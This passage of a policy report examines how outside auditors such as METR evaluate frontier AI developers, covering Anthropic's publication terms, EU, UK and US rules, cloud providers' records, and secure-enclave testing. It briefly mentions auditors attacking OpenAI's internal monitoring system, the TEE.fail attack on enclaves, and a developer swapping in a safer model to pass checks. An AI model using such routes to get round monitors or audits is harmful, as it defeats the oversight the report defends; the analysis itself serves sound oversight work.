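Anthropic has agreed to different terms for different pieces of METR's work, as the table shows.

| Work by METR | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Review of its assessment of automated research, 5 November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |
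| Study of how much AI speeds up its research, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information |
| Embedded team of six, announced 15 October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Can require redaction of certain sensitive findings, but has no veto |

Anthropic did not use its veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. A veto can still mislead the public, because readers see only the reviews that a company lets through. If auditors wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocked two of the critical ones, readers would see two critical reviews out of eight, or 25%, when the true share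 was 40%.

Anthropic has tolerated criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey it cited was small and badly framed. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are good evidence that one developer will publish unflattering judgments, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened a product launch.

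Redactions have caused more trouble than vetoes. Anthropic heavily redacted the study of research speed, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't assess it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of a redacted audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

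One of the study's main conclusions depends on compute. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica lists training compute among the internal data that METR reviewed. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other suppliers hold records of the same machines, so they could confirm the figures without making them public. This would be consistent with Anthropic's stated position, which gives compute as an example of information that is too commercially sensitive to publish but suitable for evaluators to see.

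The embedded team has the best terms on publication. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though EconoTimes notes that the company can still require some redactions. Other developers have allowed more limited access. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

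### What the law requires

Governments have so far preferred to make developers describe outside assessment, or promise it, rather than to give auditors rights of their own.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | To give access if the Commission, or experts it appoints, evaluates a model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | To have outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risk, with exceptions |
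| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | To publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosures broadly like California's |
| White House accord | Voluntary | To work with an independent external auditor |

The EU code has the most detailed requirements, but a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. The AI Act itself is stronger because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. Those experts work for the Commission, so an auditor can't use this power on its own.

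SB 53 does not require audits, but it does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that includes an annual audit in its framework is therefore legally required to have one, at least until it rewrites the framework. The law may also encourage developers to promise as little as possible.

The federal accord covers internal controls and board oversight as well as audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories have since set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Such a board could press companies to give auditors access, but it would need statutory powers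 to compel them.

None of the five rules gives an auditor a right against a cloud provider. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have required firms that run large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train such a model, and to be able to shut down those customers' jobs. But it would have given the auditor access to the developer's material, not to the cluster operator's records.

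European financial law shows that a right to inspect a cloud provider is possible. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that uses a cloud for critical work must have a contract that lets the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the provider, including on site. A rule for AI developers could likewise give the right to the customer and tie it to the customer's own services.

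Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further than the accord. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Requiring embedded evaluators would strengthen their bargaining position, because a developer could no longer end an awkward assessment by declining to renew a contract.

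An embedded evaluator would also need the cloud provider's help less often. Someone with an employee's access could read the invoices from Amazon and log in to the developer's cloud account. But a dishonest developer might hide a second account, and the provider is the obvious party to ask about it.

### What a cloud firm could add

Some of the powers people attribute to cloud firms are already in use, but nobody has publicly used them to support a safety audit of a frontier developer.

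| Power | What cloud firms or similar companies already do | What remains a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open hardware or logs | Share general security audits with customers; accept inspections for European banks | Let a safety auditor inspect the machines or logs behind a frontier model |
| Refuse service | AWS dropped the social network Parler in 2021; Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 | Cut off a developer that refuses an audit |
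| Require an audit | Card networks require security assessments of large merchants | Require an audit before hosting a frontier model |
| Rent out secure enclaves | Azure and Google Cloud rent protected machines with Nvidia H100s | Offer a ready-made service for testing frontier models |

Cloud firms normally refuse to let auditors open a server. To avoid having thousands of customers' auditors in their buildings, they hire one audit firm to check their security and share its report. Such a report can show that AWS controls who enters a data centre, but it doesn't cover what Anthropic did with the chips there.

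In 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without opening the customer's data, and then disabled specific storage and AI services. The case shows that a cloud firm can enforce its terms on a powerful customer without cutting off every service. But Microsoft acted only after journalists raised the problem, and the customer was not one of its largest sources of income.

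A provider could also refuse to serve the auditor. Evaluators ask models to write malware and let agents attack test networks, which can look like a breach of the provider's acceptable-use rules. If the provider suspends an auditor's account two weeks before a model's release, even by mistake, the auditor may lose the whole audit.

A few private companies can make auditing widespread without a law, as the card networks have done. Visa and Mastercard each generally require a yearly security assessment from merchants that handle more than six million transactions a year on their cards. Merchants comply because they need to accept the cards. If AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle all demanded an audit report before hosting a frontier training run, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble avoiding an audit.

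The idea has three serious weaknesses. The demand would fall mainly on developers that rent computing power, and would largely miss Google, Meta and xAI. Rival cloud providers that agreed to turn away unaudited customers could face an antitrust case. The providers would also decide what counts as an adequate audit, although some of them own part of the developer or compete with it. A government could solve the last two problems by setting the standard itself and asking providers only to check for a certificate.

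### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

Secure enclaves address a narrower problem. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an auditor doesn't want to hand over its test questions, since a developer that has seen the questions could train its model to pass. An enclave lets them run the test without either side seeing the other's secret. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and calculate a score. Both read the code.
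2. Each of them calculates the program's hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters even one character.
3. The cloud firm starts the program on a machine whose processor isolates it. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so the cloud firm's own software cannot read it.
4. The processor calculates the hash of the code it has actually loaded and signs it with a secret key built in by the chip's manufacturer. This signed proof of what code is running is called an attestation. It includes a random number that the parties have just supplied, which stops anyone from reusing an old proof.
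5. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with their own. If both match, the developer sends the enclave the key to its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the key to its encrypted questions.
6. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as the share of dangerous questions that the model answered. The machine then erases the rest.

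The sixth step protects the weights only if the agreed result is small. A score on 100 questions has 101 possible values, so it carries log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Smuggling the model out through such scores would take more than two trillion tests. If the program released long passages of text or recorded activations, far more could leak, and the developer would have good reason to be stricter.

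OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying private data, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 enclaves. This showed that a developer and a government evaluator could run such a joint test on commercially available chips. The pilot used a small system that was not in commercial use, so no valuable secrets were at stake.

A frontier model would be harder because it needs dozens of chips, and the enclave has to protect the traffic between them as well as each chip's memory. Encryption may also slow the test, which matters for agents that run for hours.

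The method works well for audits with a fixed set of questions. It works less well when an investigator finds something strange and wants to try a series of new questions, because each change to the program might need a fresh review by the developer. An auditor who studies a model's internals works this way most of the time.

Attestation also can't show that the developer supplied the right model. A developer could load a safer version than the one it sells and still pass every check, because the code would be genuine. To prevent this, the enclave can publish a hash of the weights, which the auditor compares with hashes from the machines that serve customers. If those machines are in a rented data centre, the cloud firm would have to support attestation on them too.

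### Trusting a few clouds and chip makers

Concentration could make enclaves much cheaper to use. If each of ten auditors arranged a separate enclave with each of five developers, they might need as many as 50, each with its own contracts and security reviews. If the three main hyperscalers each offered a standard enclave, the developers' security teams would have three designs to examine, and every auditor could use them. Three companies would also find it easier than thirty to agree on a common format for attestations.

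The auditor would then rely on very few companies. An H100 enclave depends on Nvidia for the AI chip, on Intel or AMD for the main processor, and on the cloud firm for the building. A serious flaw in one product would cast doubt on every audit that had used it.

This has already come close to happening. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. On AMD machines they recovered secret keys from software running inside the protected area, or enclave. On Intel machines they recovered the keys that sign attestations, which let whoever holds them make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. They also showed how an attacker could use these keys to undermine Nvidia's protection. Unlike most hackers, a cloud firm has the physical access to the machine that the attack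 requires.

An auditor should ask who operates the data center before relying on an enclave's cryptographic guarantees. If Claude were tested in an enclave on Google Cloud's TPUs, Google would be the chip designer, the data center operator, a part-owner of Anthropic and the maker of a rival model. Amazon would be in a similar position if the test ran on its Trainium chips. Anthropic's software already runs on several families of chips, so the same test could run on Nvidia hardware at a neocloud that owns no shares in Anthropic, provided Anthropic trusted the neocloud's security enough to send its weights there.

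## Which remedies would help auditors without weakening oversight of the cloud?

The remedies governments have adopted so far mostly make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, which helps auditors only a little. Giving auditors a legal right to providers' records, in a common format, would help them more without weakening regulators' oversight.

A remedy can help auditing by making it easier for auditors to get compute, or by increasing the independence of auditors and of the cloud providers that report on developers. It should also preserve regulators' ability to see large training runs. No single remedy does all of this well.

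### What the Digital Markets Act requires of AWS and Azure

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to make AWS and Azure comply with the DMA, and the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for violations. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) highlights two duties that apply directly to cloud services, Articles 6(6) and 6(9).

Article 6(6) stops a gatekeeper from restricting users who want to switch between the applications and services they reach through its platform. Microsoft could not, for example, prevent an auditor on Azure from using another company's database there. Article 6(9) makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Users can export, free of charge, the data they supplied or generated, and the gatekeeper must provide tools for doing so and continuous, real-time access to the data. An auditor should therefore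 be able to move its test logs out of AWS without paying an egress fee, though it would still have to adapt its software to the new provider.

Few of the other duties suit the cloud, because lawmakers wrote them for services that connect businesses with consumers. Many deal with advertising, app stores, search rankings or messaging. *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?* (Tyagi, 2026) explains that the Commission's impact assessment for the DMA discussed the cloud only as part of larger ecosystems of services. Tyagi lists just ten provisions that apply to cloud providers, one of them only in part.

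The EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't stop AWS from charging an auditor far more per chip than it charges Anthropic. Article 6(12) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access, but it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

Article 6(2) may matter more to auditing than the two duties Kirkwood highlights. It forbids a gatekeeper from using non-public data that business customers generate on its platform to compete with them. Anthropic has told investors that it worries about suppliers learning from its use of their machines. Easing that worry would give a developer less reason to leave its supplier. The ban doesn't weaken oversight, because it covers competitive use of the data, not reports to a regulator.

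Article 6(10) could be even more useful. It entitles business customers, and third parties they authorise, to free, real-time access to the data their use of the service generates. On a plain reading, a developer could authorise its auditor, and Amazon would then have to give the auditor the developer's usage records. No court has said whether those records include chip-hours and utilisation. The Commission could settle this itself, because Article 8 lets it open proceedings and specify within six months how a gatekeeper must comply with Article 6.

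Even on the generous reading, Article 6(10) would cover only some frontier models. It wouldn't apply to Google, Oracle, CoreWeave or SpaceX. The DMA also protects customers in the EU, so it might cover a French developer that trained on Azure but probably not Anthropic's training in Indiana. The developer would still have to consent.

Some critics think the Commission has chosen the wrong law. *Why Use the Digital Markets Act for Cloud?* (Unekbas, 2026) argues that the EU already has a law for switching between clouds, the Data Act, and that an understaffed Commission should use it fully before starting on the DMA. As of May, the Commission had not drawn up the "EU Cloud Rulebook" that the Data Act provides for. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* adds that national authorities enforce the Data Act while the Commission enforces the DMA, and that two overlapping regimes could discourage investment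 in European data centres. If lower investment made chips scarcer, auditors would suffer too.

The criticism is fair on switching. But the Data Act's switching rules don't stop a provider from using a customer's data to compete with that customer, and Unekbas accepts that the Data Act and the DMA are not substitutes. The Commission itself is still investigating whether the DMA can deal with the cloud effectively.

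### Britain's voluntary commitments

On 31 March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft. It could instead have investigated whether to give their cloud businesses "strategic market status", the UK's counterpart to gatekeeper status. That designation would have let the CMA impose binding rules.

The annexes to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) list what AWS and Microsoft promised. UK customers who switch even a single service can move their data out free for 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than the cost of the transfer. They also agreed to write these terms into UK contracts and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

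In the earlier example, an auditor with a petabyte of logs on AWS saved about $85,000 by moving to a neocloud for four weeks. A UK auditor who pays no egress fee would save about $139,000 on the same move. But the direct connections so far link only the three hyperscalers, and the cheapest chips are usually at neoclouds. Microsoft's longer switching period also applies only to services in its UK data centres, so it would not help a London auditor with logs in Virginia.

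The CMA's board said an investigation into Microsoft's business software would bring the greatest immediate benefit, because Microsoft had made no material progress on its licensing terms. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for that investigation, which matters little to auditors who work on Linux. For cloud services, the board preferred to keep talking to the two companies and review progress after six months.

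Lawyers and smaller cloud firms criticised this choice. Macfarlanes points out that without a designation, third parties have no formal standing and no statute provides for monitoring or enforcing the promises. If the companies break them, the CMA would have to start an investigation before it could impose anything, and it says an investigation can take nine months. The head of Civo, a small British provider, said voluntary arrangements would "not provide real impact" (ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*). Some were also uneasy that the CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, though Kirkwood (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that he took no part in the decision.

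The best defence of the CMA is that it got results quickly. By October both companies had dropped their fees for customers who leave and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026)). Contract terms are also stronger than a promise because a customer can sue over them. The CMA wants further changes, especially to make it easier to manage logins across clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation. In November it began collecting evidence on access management and on Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services* (2026)).

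Even if AWS and Microsoft keep every promise, auditors will gain no right to a developer's records. But an auditor could ask AWS for a standard way to export usage records, since AWS already takes requests from customers for features that help different clouds work together. The CMA plans to look at the requests both companies receive.

### The Data Act's ban on switching charges

The Data Act covers cloud providers of all sizes that serve customers in the EU, including Google, Oracle and the neoclouds. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge customers for switching, including through egress fees. Until then, they may charge only what the switch costs them.

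Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that providers can still charge ordinary service fees and fees for moving data between two clouds used in parallel, and that customers may still have to pay their own migration costs. DLA Piper (2025) adds that the ban on switching fees doesn't cover penalties for ending a contract early if the customer knew about them before signing.

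Those penalties can easily exceed the egress fee. Suppose an auditor commits to 64 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each, which costs about $1.54 million, but wants to leave after six months. If the penalty is half the remaining payments, the auditor would owe about $384,000, roughly seven times what AWS would charge to move a petabyte.

An auditor can avoid the problem by renting for a few weeks at a time, but short rentals usually cost more per hour and may be unavailable when chips are scarce. The Data Act therefore helps auditors modestly. It doesn't make training runs harder to see, because a provider keeps its billing records when a developer leaves.

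### Separating clouds from models

Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, has proposed separating the cloud business from the business of building models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made an early case for separation in 2023. The strictest version would bar any company from owning both, while a milder one would let a company keep both but require separate management, accounts and records.

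Fully separating AI labs from data centres would do more for the independence of providers than any other remedy. It would also let regulators see more of the compute that developers use, because more of it would come from outside companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, had about 48% of the compute available to the five leading US developers. If Google and SpaceX had to separate their labs from their data centres, the share supplied by outside companies would rise to about 84%. Meta owns the remaining 16% and would not be covered by a rule that applied only to companies renting computing to others.

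A separated cloud firm would still want to keep its customers. In the earlier example, making honest reporting the cheaper choice would require a penalty of $10 billion after separation, down from $66 billion but still very large.

Opponents can reasonably say that AI developers benefit from their ties to cloud companies. Google designs its chips and models together, and Amazon's money paid for much of Anthropic's early growth. But Anthropic trains on Google's chips without being part of Google, which suggests that contracts can achieve much of what common ownership does. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, so it now depends less on its suppliers for capital. A young developer might still need their money, and a ban on investments by cloud companies could leave frontier development to companies that are already rich.

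The law's effect would depend on its details. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court held that the ban did not cover goods from a company in which the railway merely owned shares. A cloud law with the same gap would not cover Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether developers could still run their own data centres, as Anthropic plans to do. If they could, the largest developers might replace their outside suppliers, and regulators would see less.

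### Licensing and checking the providers

Heim and colleagues propose spot checks on providers and suggest that licences might keep providers independent of their customers. A licence could require a provider to keep certain records, disclose its investments in developers and let inspectors compare the number of chips it has with the number it has bought.

Random checks catch repeated lying more reliably than a single lie. If inspectors recheck 10% of reported jobs, a provider that falsifies one report has a 10% chance of being caught, while one that falsifies ten has a 65% chance. The lie that matters most is about a single enormous training run, but there are few jobs of that size, so inspectors could recheck all of them and keep the random checks for smaller ones. Inspectors could hire independent auditors for this work, giving them experience with providers' records and an income that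 doesn't come from developers.

Licensing tends to protect established firms, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a licence from a company that hospitals and banks depend on. A narrow licence would greatly reduce both problems. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips like those in the earlier training example. If only larger clusters needed a licence, most neoclouds wouldn't have to apply, and a regulator could close one cluster to AI training without disrupting a hospital's booking system.

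### Compute for auditors

A government could reserve chips for auditors, either on public supercomputers or by requiring large providers to set some aside. The number needed would be tiny. Twenty rentals a year like the one priced earlier, each using 64 chips for four weeks, would take 860,160 chip-hours. About 98 chips running all year could supply that, and renting the time at October's neocloud price would cost $2.4 million.

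Chips alone would not help much with closed models, where the main cost is tokens. If each of the twenty audits also used $400,000 of tokens, the tokens would cost $8 million, more than three times as much as the chips. A useful programme would therefore pay for both. It would cost about $10 million a year, roughly a thousandth of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon.

Auditors could become dependent on whoever allocates their compute. A provider could be slow to supply an auditor who had criticised it, and officials could favour auditors who were lenient with a national champion. Vouchers would reduce the risk from providers, because auditors could spend them with any provider that met a security standard. An independent body would fund the vouchers from a levy on developers. Auditors would still depend on the body that issued the vouchers, so it would need published criteria and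 an appeals process.

Public money would be most valuable if it funded a highly secure cluster for white-box tests, run by an operator with no stake in any developer. The market doesn't yet offer one. To get developers to put their weights there, a government might have to require it by law.

### A right to the provider's records

A law could give accredited auditors the right to ask any cloud provider how many chips a developer used, for how long and at what average utilisation. The developer would first have to give the auditor a list of its suppliers. Each supplier would then answer the auditor directly.

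A dishonest developer would leave a supplier off the list it gives the auditor, but state monitoring could help expose the omission. If cloud providers report their largest customers to a regulator, the auditor can show the regulator the list and ask whether it is complete. The regulator only needs to answer yes or no, which reveals very little about anyone else's business.

Cloud firms and developers would object that these figures are valuable secrets. A rival that knew how many chips Anthropic was using each month could guess when its next model was due. But auditors already see more sensitive things, including unreleased models, and the law could punish leaks.

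A harder legal objection in the US is that a court might treat an auditor who is accredited by the government and reports to it as an arm of the government. The privacy limits on official demands for records could then apply to the auditor. A federal law that let providers challenge a demand before a neutral judge would probably address most of this concern.

This remedy would give auditors evidence about developers that rent compute, without relying on those developers to prepare it. At present, auditors can get such evidence only with the developer's permission. The remedy wouldn't make compute cheaper or provide a second source of evidence about a developer that runs its own data centres.

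### Three providers or thirty?

Several of these remedies aim to help smaller providers win customers, but having more providers would seem to make a regulator's job harder. Suppose a developer splits a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations equally among its providers, and the law requires a report on any customer that uses at least 10²⁶ operations. The developer would be reported if it used three providers but not if it used four, because each share would then fall below the threshold.

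If a training run is split evenly among three providers, each handles just over 10²⁶ operations and has to report. Splitting the same run among thirty would leave each with about 10²⁵, too few to require a report, so unless the rules change, a more competitive cloud market would let the run go unreported.

A common reporting standard could fix this. Every provider would record the same few facts in the same format, including a standard identifier for the customer, and send them to one agency, which would add them up. Finance has such an identifier, a 20-character code for each legal entity. Governments backed it after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 and regulators struggled to work out which firms had dealings with its many subsidiaries. The technical work should be manageable, since AWS has already published a register of data formats for more than 200 services to comply with the Data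 Act.

The standard would also save auditors time. Suppose an auditor needs 40 hours to understand a record format and then two hours to check each provider's records.

| | Three providers, own formats | Thirty providers, own formats | Thirty providers, common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's time | 126 hours | 1,260 hours | 100 hours |
| Can the agency see the whole run? | Yes | No | Yes, if small shares are reported too |
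| Chance that at least one provider's records are false, at 5% each | 14% | 79% | 79% |
| False records needed to hide 10²⁶ operations | One provider's | Ten providers' | Ten providers' |

With these invented figures, an auditor spends less time on thirty providers that share a standard than on three that don't. Having more providers makes it more likely that at least one will falsify records, but each false record hides much less. To hide 10²⁶ operations, a developer needs the help of only one provider if it uses three, but ten if it uses thirty, and any employee of those ten could expose the scheme.

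The standard would reduce cloud customers' privacy. To catch shares of 10²⁵ operations with some margin, the agency might collect reports on every customer that used more than 10²⁴. Reaching that threshold takes about 320 of the example's chips for 90 days, which costs about $1.9 million at neocloud prices, so the agency would learn about many companies that are nowhere near the frontier. It would also hold a database that foreign spies would want to read. Providers could instead keep the detailed records themselves and send only totals.

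A standard can't remove the cost of inspecting thirty companies instead of three, or the greater risk of theft if developers store their weights in more places. But regulators may not often have to choose between helping auditors and keeping oversight of the cloud strong, because more competition among small providers would give auditors more options while leaving frontier training in the same few data centres.

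### The remedies compared

The ratings in this table assume that companies comply and that governments enforce the rules.

| Remedy | Regulator's view of large training runs | Auditors' access to compute | Independence of auditors or providers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA duties on AWS and Azure | Unchanged | Slightly better | Slightly better, through limits on using customers' data | Omits Google; few duties fit the cloud |
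| UK voluntary commitments | Unchanged | Slightly better | Slightly better, since leaving is cheaper | The CMA can't enforce them directly |
| Data Act | Unchanged | Slightly better | Slightly better, since leaving is cheaper | Early termination penalties remain |
| Separation of clouds and models | Better, unless developers build their own data centres | Little change | Much better for providers | Slow and disruptive; could cut off investment |
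| Licensing and spot checks | Better | Little change | Better for providers | Could protect established firms |
| Vouchers or public compute | Unchanged | Much better | Better if an independent body pays | Closed models still require permission |
| Right to providers' records | Unchanged, or better if auditors share findings | No change | Better for auditors | No second source for self-supply |
| Common reporting standard | Better, especially with many providers | Slightly better, if it lets more providers compete | Better, since each provider matters less | Collects data on more customers |
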